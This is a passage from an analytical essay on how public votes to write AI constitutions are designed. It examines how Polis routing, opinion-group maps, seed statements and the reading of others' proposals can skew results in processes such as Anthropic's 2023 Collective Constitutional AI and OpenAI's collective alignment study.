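But an opinion group probably influences people less than a party does. Nobody arrives loyal to one, since the software works out the groups from the votes, and a voter can change groups as she votes on more statements. Macy's participants also saw the label on the statement they were about to answer, while a Polis user has to open a group on the map to see its statements, and she may already have voted on many of them by then.

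The map could still do harm despite these two differences. In three experiments summarised in the US National Science Foundation's research repository, people saw charts of simulated poll results on public policies and then gave their own opinions. Some charts showed the opinions of all US adults, and others showed those of Democrats or Republicans. People's opinions moved significantly towards those of the group shown, and the party charts could drive Democrats and Republicans further apart. These charts used real parties and appeared just before people answered, so they are closer to Macy's label than to the Polis map. How much the map itself changes votes remains uncertain.

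The map also carries a risk that party labels don't, because it may influence the votes that the software uses to draw the groups. In Macy's survey, labels caused answers on unrelated issues to become correlated. Of the 190 pairs of issues, 129 were significantly correlated in at least one of the worlds with labels, but the correlations in one world explained on average only 3% of the variation in those of another. In two of the worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely than others to expect a better life in 100 years, while in a third they were more likely to expect one. Polis uses correlations of this kind to find opinion groups.

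Suppose a map divides voters into two equal groups that don't really disagree about anything, and that each voter then follows her own group with probability *p*, with the groups on opposite sides of every statement. If agree counts as +1 and disagree as −1, the correlation between any two statements is (2*p* − 1)² in size. At Macy's figure of 62%, that is less than 0.06, which is hardly noticeable. But all these small correlations separate voters along the same line. With *m* statements, and with each statement's votes having a variance of 1, the variance along that line is

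$$1+(m-1)(2p-1)^2.$$

For 20 statements, this is 2.09, compared with 0.94 in every other direction. Polis builds its map from the directions in which votes vary most, so it would place the two groups at opposite ends. Later voters would see a clear division that the map had helped create. Since Polis never finds fewer than two groups, a false division could start from chance patterns in the early votes. Real voters would presumably follow an unnamed group less faithfully than a party, which would weaken the effect.

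Dividing the groups can also change which rules make the list. A running count tends to raise agreement with a popular rule in both groups, but a group label can raise it in one and lower it in the other. Macy's participants went from roughly even odds of taking their own side to roughly 62 to 38, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. A rule with 86% agreement in both groups has a group-aware consensus score of 0.74. If a label multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.6 in one group and divided them by 1.6 in the other, agreement would become 91% and 79%, and the score would fall to 0.72. The rule would then drop off the list, because the 2023 cut-off was 0.723, even though overall support had hardly changed.

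A convener might reply that a group's opinion helps a busy voter, who can reasonably rely on people who share her values. This argument is more persuasive when the group has thought about the rule. In Macy's survey, a Democrat who followed the blue text was often relying on a few strangers who had answered first, and would probably have reconsidered if she had known that.

Like the vote counts, the map is safest to show once voting has closed. A convener who needs to show it earlier to keep people interested could show it to each person after they finish voting, provided they can't change their answers. Questions about party membership should also come at the end, since Macy and colleagues asked theirs first in an experiment designed to make party matter.

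## Choosing which statements each voter sees, and in what order

Even when the counts, the ranking and the map are hidden, early voters can still affect later ones in one way. Polis uses the votes already cast to choose which statement each person sees next, which is called routing. Voters learn nothing about one another from routing, but many stop long before the end of the list, so it largely determines how many votes each proposed rule receives.

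This matters beyond the 2023 vote because the Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* framework lets any group write a constitution for an AI model. The group's members vote on one another's principles through Polis.

Small and colleagues explain that Polis favours statements that help place people on the opinion map, statements that may build consensus, and new statements, so that people have a chance to notice them. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, the software also shows a statement less often if people keep passing on it, because passes may mean it is unclear or irrelevant.

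### The routing formula

Gelauff derived the exact rule from the source code while studying 119 Polis conversations. Take a statement with *A* agree votes and *P* passes out of *S* votes in total. The software first calculates smoothed rates of agreeing and passing,

$$a=\frac{A+1}{S+2},\qquad p=\frac{P+1}{S+2},$$

which both start at one half. It then gives the statement a weight:

$$\text{weight}=\left[(1-p)\,(E+1)\,a\,\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2.$$

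*E* is the statement's extremity, its distance from the centre of the opinion map. Statements that divide the groups lie far from the centre, so they get more weight. The last factor is a novelty bonus, which is 9 for a statement with no votes, 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen, and then approaches 1. The software squares the product of the factors, so a statement with twice the product gets four times the weight. It then picks the next statement at random from those the participant hasn't voted on, with chances proportional to the weights.

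Suppose two statements have ten votes each, all agreeing with the first and all disagreeing with the second. Then *a* is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second. If everything else is equal, the first has 11² = 121 times the weight. After thirty equally unanimous votes each, the ratio is 31² = 961. It is fair to assume equal extremity, because a statement that everyone rejects divides the groups no more than one that everyone accepts.

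A pass lowers a statement's weight more than a disagree vote does, because it raises *p* as well as lowering *a*. After five agree votes, (1 − *p*)*a* is 6/7 × 6/7 = 36/49. After five passes, it is 1/7 × 1/7 = 1/49, which is 36 times smaller. This ratio is squared in the weight, so a statement that opens with five passes has 1/1,296 the weight of one that opens with five agrees.

The next table converts each weight into the chance that the next participant sees the statement. It assumes that the other 274 statements each have 84 agree votes and 16 disagree votes, that every statement has an extremity of 0, and that the participant votes on 38 statements, the average in 2023.

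| Votes on the statement so far | Weight | Chance that the next participant sees it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 66% |
| 5 agree | 13.5 | 94% |
| 4 agree, 1 pass | 6.5 | 75% |
| 5 disagree | 0.37 | 8% |
| 5 pass | 0.010 | 0.2% |
| 10 agree | 6.4 | 74% |
| 10 disagree | 0.053 | 1.1% |
| 30 agree | 1.1 | 22% |
| 30 disagree | 0.0012 | 0.03% |

Statements differ less in their chance of being seen than in their weight, because a participant votes on each statement only once. A statement with ten agrees has 121 times the weight of one with ten disagrees, but about 65 times the chance of being seen. For someone who votes on the entire list, the weights affect only the order in which the statements appear.

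Still, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly*, any accepted statement can appear to any participant so that votes are spread evenly, but weights this unequal would not spread them evenly. After five passes, only about one participant in 440 would see the statement. A single agree vote would then multiply its weight by 7.5, so it could recover, but in a vote of a thousand people, several hundred might take part before that happened.

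Five passes in a row are rare, but if 90% of people would agree with a statement and 10% would pass, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the first five voters will pass. A single pass at that stage halves the statement's weight, so two equally popular rules can get quite different exposure for a while just because of who saw them first.

This affects how precisely the convener can measure public opinion, though it doesn't by itself change anyone's answer. If 85% of the public would agree with a statement, the recorded share is typically off by about three percentage points with 139 votes and by eight with 20. A statement with very few votes also scores poorly on group-aware consensus, because that measure starts each group's estimated agreement at one half. With two groups, even a rule that everyone supports can't reach the 2023 cut-off until at least ten people have voted on it.

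Weighted routing can also make the average recorded share slightly too low. If a statement's first voters happen to be less favourable than voters overall, it gets fewer later votes to correct its share. If they happen to be more favourable, it gets plenty of later votes, which bring its share closer to the true value. Errors on the low side therefore last longer.

The most extreme ratios do little harm if a convener only wants a list of popular rules, since a rule that thirty people in a row have rejected was not going to make the list. The treatment of passes is more worrying, because a rule about how a model should express uncertainty may draw passes from people who don't understand the wording, even if those who do understand it strongly agree. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges a debate over whether treating passes this way holds back expert statements. However, Gelauff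 found that statements which moderators later rejected had drawn 6.7 percentage points more passes than comparable statements, without drawing significantly more disagreement. Passes seem to carry some information about quality, though five of them are weak grounds for hiding a rule from nearly everyone.

### How much of the list people reach

The choice of which statements each voter sees matters most when people vote on a small part of a long list. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in Taiwan's well-known Polis vote on ride-sharing voted on an average of 10.57 of 197 statements, about 5%. A more recent vote on AI had over 1,000 American participants, about 150 seed statements and about 1,000 statements from participants. *Understanding Americans’ Views on AI* (Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill) reports an average of 77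 votes per person. That is twice the 2023 average, but only about 7% of the list, compared with 14% in 2023.

Gelauff divides Polis conversations into "exhaustible" ones, which participants tended to finish, and open-ended ones. The exhaustible conversations had a median of 85 statements, and the median participant voted on 93% of those available. The open-ended ones had a median of 208 statements, and the median participant voted on 15%. This difference partly follows from the definition, but people put in similar effort in both kinds. The median participant cast 33 votes in a first session in the exhaustible conversations and 27 in the open-ended ones, and spent 226 seconds in both.

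People may try harder when the end is in sight, as Gelauff suggests, but nobody has tested this by randomly assigning people to lists of different lengths. Across all the conversations, lists with 10% more statements had only about 2% more votes per person. At that rate, doubling a list's length would raise votes per person by about 14% and cut votes per statement by 43%. When planning, a convener can assume that each participant will cast a nearly fixed number of votes, so each added statement will leave fewer votes for the others.

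Statements submitted late get a smaller share of the votes. Only about 8.5% of participants came back for a second session, so someone who votes on the first day will probably never see a rule proposed on the third. If moderators take two days to approve a statement, nobody who votes in the meantime can see it. In the largest conversation Gelauff studied, in which 33,547 people helped to set the programme of the German political movement Aufstehen, 26% of the responses came in the first 24 hours.

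The novelty bonus partly makes up for a statement's late arrival. Under the assumptions of the table above, a new statement that everyone likes would get 20 votes from about the next 30 participants. If Polis chose statements with equal probability, that would take about 145 participants. The bonus helps less when moderators approve fifty statements at once, because the new statements compete with one another.

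Early voters have the opposite problem, since they vote before most of the proposals exist. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, studied a related process in which simulated voters read a selection of others' arguments before voting. The share of the available reasoning that each voter saw varied about five times as much between voters within a run as between runs, which the researchers attribute to fewer arguments being available to early voters. The exact figures from a simulation mean little for real people, but real early voters face the same limit, because no selection rule can show them something that nobody has written yet.

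### The routing error of 2025–2026

Polis gave every statement the same chance of being shown until January 2018, when it switched to weighted routing. A programming error made the weights uniform again from March 2025 until July 2026. Gelauff found the error by reading the code.

The accident might help explain why Polis results generally show so much agreement. Of the statements that received at least ten votes from people other than their author, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. Perhaps people mostly propose things that others like. But weighted routing could also raise that figure by showing unpopular statements to so few voters that they never reach ten votes and aren't counted. Comparing conversations with and without the weights would show how much of the agreement comes from routing.

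Gelauff's figures suggest that routing keeps few unpopular statements below the vote threshold. If it kept many there, the share should rise steeply as the threshold goes up, but it rises only from 80.2% among statements with at least one vote to 83.6% among those with at least fifty.

Nobody has yet made the direct comparison, because it requires knowing which conversations the error affected. Conveners can run Polis on their own servers, often in modified versions, and the published files don't record every change to the software. The Slovak organisation DEMDIS, which ran 22 of the 119 conversations, uses a separate copy of the code that may never have had the error. Gelauff also describes the faulty routing as uniform in one place and "semi-uniform" in another.

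The votes could help identify the affected conversations. Under uniform routing, the number of votes on a statement should depend only on how long it was available, while under weighted routing it should also depend on how people responded to it. Even then, any difference between the conversations of 2025 and 2026 and earlier ones could be due to their different topics and conveners. Conversations that were open when the routing changed would allow a cleaner comparison, but there may be very few of them because the median conversation lasted 11 days.

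A convener could run a better experiment by assigning participants to weighted or uniform routing at random. Halpern and colleagues suggest dividing participants between routing algorithms so that a new one can operate alongside the platform's own, and making that division random would take little extra work.

The error also lasted about 16 months, which supports Syed and colleagues' argument that in a binding civic vote, the rule for choosing what people see should be public and simple enough for a participant to recompute. Polis's rule is public, which is how Gelauff could find the mistake. But participants could not have noticed it from their own screens, and the published files don't record which statements the software showed to whom.

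### Whether the seed statements mattered in 2023

*Collective Constitutional AI* concludes that its 21 seed statements were unlikely to have materially affected the final output. The list eventually grew to 275 statements, and the paper argues that only the first few voters would have been more likely to see the seeds.

The routing rule partly supports this reasoning. Standard Polis used weighted routing at the time of the vote, and the team had modified the software but apparently not its routing. If so, a seed statement would have lost most of its novelty bonus after 20 votes and then competed with other statements on equal terms.

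Polis also has an optional setting that shows seeds to everyone first. If the team had used it, the seeds would have received about 21,000 votes, or 55% of the total. The team's explanation implies that it didn't use the setting. Counting each seed's votes in the individual votes the team published would show whether this is right. If it is, each seed should have somewhat more than the overall average of 139 votes. If not, each should have close to 1,000.

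Besides being shown to voters, the seeds could affect the output directly, because they were also candidates for the constitution. Comparing the published lists shows that nine of the 21 seeds were included, either alone or merged with other statements. They contributed to nine of the 75 principles, or 12%. Five of those nine were among the seven seeds that the team had adapted from Anthropic's existing constitution.

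The seed statements had no obvious advantage in the voting. About 43% of them were included, compared with a little under half of all statements, and several of the seeds had been written to be controversial. Gelauff found a similar pattern elsewhere. A majority agreed with 70% of the opening seeds and 84% of the statements from participants.

Without the seeds, the constitution would probably still have included the ideas in five of the nine. Participants independently proposed close equivalents of these five, such as "AI should not encourage racism" beside the seed about racist or sexist remarks. The team's record of merged statements contains no close equivalent of the other four, which concern threatening behaviour, torture and slavery, a list of human rights, and giving information only when confident of it. Three of those four came from Anthropic's constitution.

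That doesn't prove the public would have left them out. Someone who wanted a rule against torture had no reason to propose one after seeing it on the list, and the moderators removed duplicates. The published votes can't show what people would have written without the seeds. But because the team capped the list at 95 distinct ideas, every idea that came only from a seed took the place of one from a participant.

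One of these seeds also affected how Anthropic presented the result. Its 2023 post, also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives two examples of public principles that resemble the company's own. The first, on respect for human rights, is a seed that the team had adapted from the company's constitution, so the resemblance shows that participants approved of the idea, not that they came up with it.

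The team was probably right that routing gave the seed statements little lasting advantage, but the seeds may still have made a material difference. A convener can avoid this problem by labelling each principle in the final list as the organisers' or the participants', or by using seeds only as examples and not counting votes on them.

### Order effects in ballots and surveys

Polis shows participants one statement at a time, so no statement gets the advantage of leading a popularity-ranked list. But participants still see the statements in some order, and an earlier question can change the answer to a later one.

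The best-known evidence on how candidate order affects elections comes from California, which sets the order by lottery. A 2008 study by Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai, cited in *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (2026), analysed the state's elections from 1978 to 2002. Being listed first helped candidates in primaries, where voters choose between members of the same party. In general elections, it had a significant effect only for minor parties and nonpartisan offices. Order seems to matter most when voters have little else to go on, as is the case with many proposed rules for AI. Unlike a voter choosing one candidate, though, a Polis participant can agree with every statement.

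*Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (2022) examines the effect of candidate order in ranked-choice elections, where voters rank candidates by preference. It uses three survey experiments, including one on Oakland's 2022 mayoral race, and randomises the order of candidates separately for each person. The same design would suit a vote on AI rules because it evens out the effect of order across participants and lets the convener measure it.

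Surveys are the closer comparison, because each question gets its own answer. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters. A little over a third said yes when this question came first, but nearly three-quarters did when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, presumably because people wanted to be consistent.

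Rules for AI include similar pairs. For example, two seed statements in 2023 said that an AI should present both sides of political issues and that it should put the needs of marginalised communities first. A participant who has just agreed with the first may find it harder to agree with the second. If the order is random, about half the participants who see both will see each one first, so the effects on the average partly cancel out. Weighted routing upsets this balance because it tends to show new, divisive and popular statements early. It could therefore affect how participants answer as well as which statements they see, though nobody appears to have measured this in Polis.

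Fatigue could also make late answers less careful, though the available evidence is mildly reassuring. Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, studied online votes in which residents choose projects for their local government to fund. People spent more time on longer and more complex ballots but were no more likely to abandon them. But these voters had a personal interest in the outcome, and someone who finishes a ballot may still have stopped reading closely.

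### Evening out exposure

The following estimates apply several remedies to a vote the size of the one in 2023, with 1,002 people casting about 38 votes each.

| Design | Approximate votes per statement |
|---|---|
| Random order, all 275 statements present from the start | 139 |
| Random order, statement added after 90% of people have voted | 14 |
| Seven fixed blocks of about 39 statements, one block per person | 143 |
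| Ten statements shown to everyone, 28 drawn evenly from the rest | 106 for the rest |
| Submissions close after 300 people, and the other 700 vote | 260 |
| Final round in which everyone votes on the same 40 statements | 1,002 |

Showing statements in random order is enough to even out exposure if the list is complete when voting starts. Chance alone would leave most statements with between 117 and 160 votes. The serious inequality comes from statements being added after voting starts, which random order does not correct.

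Balanced blocks divide the statements into sets and give each person one set, which guarantees that equal numbers of people see each statement. The gain over random order is small. If nobody votes on statements from two different blocks, the software can't measure whether people who like a statement in one block tend to like a statement in the other, so it can't find opinion groups across the whole list. Drawing a new balanced set for each person solves this, as does showing everyone a few of the same statements.

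The software can show the statements with the fewest votes first, to guarantee each one a minimum number of votes. This works like a stronger novelty bonus that doesn't depend on whether the first voters approve, so a rule will still be shown if its first five voters happen to pass on it. But a statement that arrives late will get nearly all its votes from late voters, who may differ from early ones, especially if a campaign has just sent its supporters to the site. It will also tend to come first in their sessions, which brings back the problem of order.

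Closing submissions early prevents statements from arriving late. Halpern and colleagues recommend a deadline for this reason and note that Polis conversations have used one before. At the 2023 rates, the first 300 people would propose about 340 statements and the moderators would keep about 80, making a list of roughly 100 with the seeds. The other 700 people would then supply about 260 votes per statement. The convener would lose whatever those 700 would have proposed, but could reduce this loss by recruiting a varied first 300 or by collecting proposals from a larger group that doesn't vote.

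*Representation with Incomplete Votes* also contains the strongest objection to choosing statements without regard to earlier votes. Halpern and colleagues want to select a small set of statements that represents everyone. At a minimum, if the set has *k* statements, any group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the voters and agrees on some statement must include someone who approves of a statement in the set. Meeting this standard requires knowing which statements the same people like. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the statements each voter sees are fixed in advance, the number of voters needed in the worst case is impractical, growing at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. A method that uses earlier votes to choose which statements to show next needs far fewer voters.

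If the 2023 vote had shown each person a random selection of statements, about 19 people would have voted on both statements in any given pair, but only two or three on all three in any given set of three.

This objection matters less for an AI constitution like the one in 2023. Group-aware consensus scores each statement separately, so once the software has found the groups, it doesn't need data on which voters like which combinations of statements. A list of 75 rules also has more room for minority views than the sets of five to ten that Halpern and colleagues tested. Before testing their method on real Polis data, they also removed every statement with more than 60% approval, a filter that would have removed most of the 2023 list. Adaptive routing is more useful to a convener who wants five rules that together represent a divided public.

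Syed and colleagues provide some further support for random selection. Their carefully designed rule did no better than a random choice on the simplest measure, which was how many of the available reasons a voter saw. It did better once they included submissions that gave no reasons, but that advantage matters less when moderators have already removed the nonsense from a list of AI rules.

Showing every statement equally often still doesn't settle close cases. With 260 votes per statement, the typical error on a statement with 85% agreement is about 2.2 points, more than the gap between the median statement and the 2023 cut-off. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a process among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in which every participant finally voted on every remaining statement. Doing this with the 40 AI rules closest to the cut-off would reduce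 the typical error to about 1.1 points, but it would take about as many votes as the entire 2023 process. Since few Polis participants return unprompted, the convener would have to recruit new participants or pay earlier ones to come back.

The most practical design for a vote on a few hundred rules is to collect and moderate the proposals first, close the list, and then show it in random order to people who did not help write it. The convener should also record which statements the software shows each voter and when, as Gelauff recommends. Standard Polis files don't include this record. With it, outsiders can check that the order was random, and analysts can correct for any remaining inequality in how statements were shown.

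## Letting participants read others' proposals before writing their own

A convener who collects proposals before voting opens must decide which ones, if any, participants may read before writing their own. Someone who has read thirty proposed rules knows what a usable one looks like and which ideas are already on the list. But she may then write a similar rule and forget what she would have asked for if she hadn't read the others. This influence is harder to detect than the effect of showing a running vote count, because there are no votes to analyse for a rule that nobody proposed.

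### The 30-vote rule

Participants in the 2023 public vote could add a proposal only after voting on 30 statements, or on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, this helped reduce duplicates and nonsense. In the team's earlier pilots without seed statements, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. These are observations from running the process, not results of a randomised comparison, but they are plausible because few people have ever had to write a rule for a chatbot.

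The list opened with 21 seed statements from the organisers, so the first participants had only those to read before writing their own. Their proposals then joined the list that later participants read. The team tried to avoid steering participants in one direction by choosing varied seeds, including some about rights, some about threats to humanity and some likely to be controversial.

The seed statements evidently didn't completely limit what participants proposed. None of the 21 mentions disability, but participants proposed that the AI should be accessible to people with disabilities, and this became one of the clearest differences between the public constitution and Anthropic's own.

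Reading 30 statements can't prevent most duplicates, because 30 is only 11% of the final list of 275. Even after moderation, the team had to merge ten statements about objectivity and bias, including "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased". Someone who read 30 statements at random from the full list would have had a 69% chance of seeing at least one of those ten, but an 11% chance of seeing a given idea that appeared once. So the rule works best at preventing duplicates of ideas that people have already repeated many times.

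Duplicate proposals can also show how many people share a concern. If forty people who have read nothing all ask for an AI that admits uncertainty, the convener learns that many people care about this without being prompted. If they have read one another's proposals, some of the forty may be repeating what they read. Or 39 of them may see the idea already listed and write nothing, so the convener receives one proposal and doesn't learn that the others had the same idea. Three of the 2023 statements concerned disability, and we can't tell from the list whether three people had the same thought independently or two of them built on the first.

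Requiring participants to cast 30 votes before they can propose a statement would exclude more people in an ordinary Polis conversation than it did in 2023, when participants had to vote on 40 statements to finish anyway. The median participant in Gelauff's data cast 28 votes in a first session, and few came back for a second, so on a long list the threshold would prevent about half of the participants from ever proposing anything.

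### What happens when people see ideas first

In 1993 the psychologists Steven Smith, Thomas Ward and Jay Schumacher asked people to invent creatures for an imaginary planet. Some first saw three examples, all with four legs, antennae and a tail, and they were more likely to give their own creatures these features than people who had seen none. Asking people to make their creatures different from the examples did not remove the effect.

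In 2011 Kohn and Smith found that people who exchanged ideas while brainstorming covered fewer kinds of idea than people who worked separately, and that their ideas tended to resemble the ones they had received. But in 2000 Dugosh, Paulus and colleagues reported that playing recorded ideas to people while they brainstormed could increase the number of ideas they produced, both at the time and afterwards. The benefit depended partly on how people attended to the recording.

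These results are compatible, since a person can produce more ideas while covering less ground. They also fit the 2023 vote, where seeds seem to have helped people write something usable. But inventing a creature tests imagination, while a proposed rule is supposed to express what someone wants. A participant who reads a rule against torture and then proposes one against cruelty may have been reminded of something she cares about, and she would probably stand by her proposal if told what prompted it.

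A survey experiment described in Salganik and Levy (2012), *Wiki surveys*, comes closer to measuring preferences. Researchers asked people what they valued in a job. Virtually everyone who was given five prepared answers chose one of them, but nearly 60% of those who answered in their own words gave an answer that was not on the list. A prepared list can therefore hide what most people would have said, even when nobody sees anyone else's answer. The effect is probably weaker where the convener invites new proposals, as in a wiki survey, but a participant who sees forty statements still has reason to think that the important ones are already there.

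### Keeping participants' proposals private

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI collected participants' own words without showing them to other participants. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which they did not read. Each person saw between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking.

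Participants then rated six prepared criteria for a good answer, from −10 for something the chatbot should avoid to +10 for something it should do. They could also write and rate their own criteria. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), who published the criteria and ratings as a dataset in *CoVal*, report that participants did not see the criteria others wrote.

Hiding others' proposals until participants have written their own prevents herding among the proposals. Early proposals can't set the pattern for later ones, so an organised group gains nothing by posting its demands early.

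The main drawback is that each criterion a participant wrote was rated only by that participant. After cleaning, the dataset has about 15 criteria for each request, of which participants wrote roughly nine, and some repeat one another. For a request about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, four of the 13 listed criteria call for evidence from places that have tried it. Several people may have thought of this independently, but the dataset doesn't show how many of the others would have agreed.

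Hitzig and colleagues still have to decide how much a single rating should count. In the full version of the dataset, a criterion with an average rating *r̄* from *n* people contributes

$$\bar r\times n^{1/4}$$

to the score of an answer that meets it, before the total is rescaled. Suppose sixteen people rate a prepared criterion, and ten of them give it +10 while six give it −5. The average is 4.375, and the fourth root of 16 is 2, so the criterion contributes 8.75. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated +10 contributes 10. One enthusiastic author can thus outweigh a majority of ten to six. Group-aware consensus is much more cautious, since no statement could have reached the 2023 cut-off with fewer than ten votes.

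A second round could fix this by asking new people to rate the criteria participants wrote. There are about 9,000 of these, so rating each one sixteen times would take nearly 150,000 ratings, about 1.5 times as many as participants gave the prepared criteria. Merging duplicates first would reduce the number.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the criteria reflect more than the views of the people who wrote them. Hitzig and colleagues later recruited 297 new people, who ranked new answers to some of the same requests without seeing the criteria. When two answers had different scores, these people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, the scores combine prepared and written criteria, so the written ones might have contributed little.

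Privacy between participants also does not reduce the organisers' influence. People wrote their criteria after reading four answers and six prepared criteria, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the prepared criteria may have anchored them. The answers could have done so too, since language models wrote all of them. If all four were long and carefully balanced, a participant might never think to ask for a short one.

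It is not entirely clear how varied the answers were, because two accounts differ. OpenAI describes three answers designed to cover different realistic opinions, plus one from its GPT-4o model. Hitzig and colleagues describe generating answers from a range of viewpoints and picking four at random. If so, some sets could have left out a common opinion.

Repeating the study would not reveal this kind of anchoring. In Music Lab, song rankings diverged between separate worlds because each world had different early listeners. If every group of participants reads the same prepared material, their answers all shift in the same direction, and the close agreement between groups looks like evidence of a stable preference. A better check would be to have a random half of the participants write their criteria before seeing the prepared ones.

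### The All Our Ideas exercise on AI risk

OpenAI had already been involved in a more open process. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a two-week exercise in June 2023, whose results OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to. One thousand people, representative of the US population by age, gender, income and region, used All Our Ideas to say what they wanted from efforts to make AI safe for the public. They chose between pairs of statements and could add their own for others to judge.

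The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements on the final list, and participants wrote the other 44. Participants wrote all of the top five. If authorship made no difference, the chance of this would be about 0.3%. The winning statement was about people relying too heavily on AI systems they don't understand.

Salganik and Levy's general explanation for results like this is that the best ideas tend to come from a source that supplies many ideas, or ideas of very uneven quality, even if its average idea is worse. In two earlier votes on All Our Ideas, about New York's environment and about education for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), participants' ideas had lower average scores than the seed ideas but varied more. Participants wrote eight of the top ten ideas in the New York vote and seven of the top ten in the OECD vote. But they had written 91% and 81%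 of all the ideas in those votes, so their share of the top ten was slightly lower than their share of the total.

Participants wrote only a third of the 2023 list, so the number of their proposals can't explain that result. Part of the reason may be that the Collective Intelligence Project wrote the seeds to cover a range of risks and safeguards for which someone could develop tests, rather than to win votes. Participants were free to write what they cared about most, in words that other people might use. Officials in New York said they would have written about protecting the watershed, but a participant wrote about banning fracking there, and that idea ranked first.

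The exercise also had far more seeds than the others, and far fewer accepted proposals.

| Vote | Seeds | Participants | Accepted proposals from participants | Accepted per 100 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public vote on AI rules, 2023 | 21 | 1,002 | 254–275 | 25–27 |
| New York, 2010–11 | 25 | 1,436 | 244 | 17 |
| OECD, 2010 | 60 | 1,668 | 231 | 14 |
| AI risk, 2023 | 92 | 1,000 | 44 | 4 |

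The first row gives a range because the list of 275 may or may not include the seeds. Four votes are too few to show which of several explanations accounts for the pattern. A long seed list may persuade people that they have nothing to add. New proposals are also more likely to duplicate something on a long list, so fewer pass moderation even if people write just as many. The votes differed in topic, moderation and recruitment too, and New York's organisers also uploaded ideas from public meetings.

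Participants in the AI risk exercise probably didn't see other people's totals while voting, though they may have been able to look them up. Salganik and Levy explain that All Our Ideas let people view the scores at any time, but on a separate screen from the voting, which they considered enough to minimise herding. It is unclear whether the organisers kept that screen open in 2023, because neither the Collective Intelligence Project's description of its method nor Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), a short account by the organisation that provided the platform, mentions it.

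Showing the scores on a separate screen protects votes from influence better than it protects proposals. Voters can't choose which pair they see next, so someone who has checked the scores may wait a long time for a chance to support the leading proposal. But anyone can read the ranking and immediately write a proposal that resembles the ones at the top.

### Why voters agree more with participants' statements

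In a larger comparison using Polis conversations, Gelauff found that 84.2% of participants' statements had majority agreement, compared with 70.1% of the opening seeds. Disagree votes were also less common on participants' statements (17.0% of votes) than on opening seeds (29.4%).

One explanation is that participants imitate what they read. Gelauff suggests that people who have seen many agreeable statements may feel pressure to word their own so that most people will accept them. If so, reading other people's proposals makes the list blander, and the high agreement is weaker evidence of shared public views than it appears.

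Conveners may also write divisive seeds on purpose, as they did in 2023, because these help the software find opinion groups. Moderation could widen the gap, since the 84.2% covers only statements that moderators accepted, and rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement than comparable ones. Weighted routing is another possible cause.

When conveners added statements after voting had started, a majority agreed with 81.6% of them, nearly the same share as for participants' statements. A statement's timing therefore seems to matter more than who wrote it, perhaps because conveners had by then seen what people liked. But half of these statements came from a single conversation, and without it the figure falls to 77.1%. Some of the conveners' later statements also probably reworded participants' ideas. Almost 10% closely resembled a statement that a participant had already submitted,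 while only 0.2% resembled one that a participant submitted afterwards.

None of this shows what participants would have written without reading anything first. Ordinary Polis data can't show it either, because nearly every conversation Gelauff studied had seed statements from the start.

### The author's automatic vote

When someone submits a statement, Polis automatically records an agree vote in that person's name. It does the same for seed statements, under the organiser's name, so the automatic votes don't explain why participants' statements do better.

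The automatic vote assumes that people agree with the statements they submit. This is usually reasonable, but people may also submit a statement to see how others react, or to put an opposing view on the list. Gelauff tried to estimate how often the recorded vote is wrong. He predicted each author's position from the author's earlier votes, based on how other people's votes on those earlier statements correlated with their votes on the new one. About half of the 14,105 statements from participants had enough data for a prediction. For 1,289 of these (18.5%), the method predicted that the author would disagree.

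The true error rate is probably lower. Gelauff also predicted each author's position on the next statement they voted on that someone else had written. Authors were predicted to be only slightly more favourable to their own statements (a difference of 0.078, 95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.107). Most people presumably like their own proposals much better than someone else's, so the method must miss a lot of what authors think. Nobody has checked the predictions by asking the authors.

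One wrong vote usually makes little difference, but in a small opinion group it can decide whether a rule close to the cut-off is included. Organizers can fix this by showing authors their own statements and letting them vote on them like everyone else, or by deleting the automatic votes before scoring.

### Writing before reading

A convener can get most of the benefits of both approaches by asking for proposals twice. Each participant first writes one rule she would want, or skips the question, and then reads and votes on other people's. Afterwards she can add anything the reading brought to mind. The convener records which proposals were written before the reading and keeps count of duplicates when merging them, since ideas repeated by people who hadn't seen any other proposals are a sign of what the public cares about.

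Collecting one early proposal from each participant needn't create much more work for moderators. The 1,002 participants in 2023 submitted 1,127 proposals even with the 30-vote rule, so one each would have produced a list of about the same size. More of them would be duplicates, but Hitzig and colleagues have already used language models, with human review, to merge similar criteria.

The confusion in the pilots is the more serious problem, because people who have read nothing may not know what a usable rule looks like. The convener could show them examples from another subject, such as rules for public library staff, to teach the form without suggesting the content. A separate explanation could cover what a rule for an AI model can and can't change. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works as well as showing real seed proposals. A pilot could test this cheaply by giving half of the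 participants library rules and the other half AI rules, then comparing the number of usable proposals and the range of subjects they cover.

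## Letting participants or their AI agents discuss before they vote

A participant who reads a proposed rule learns only one sentence of what another participant thinks. If she discusses it with others for ten minutes, she also hears their reasons, notices how sure they sound and learns how they react when she disagrees. People who want a vote to record considered opinion value the reasons, but she can't hear them in a discussion without also noticing how sure the others are and how they react.

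### Meta's forum on chatbot rules

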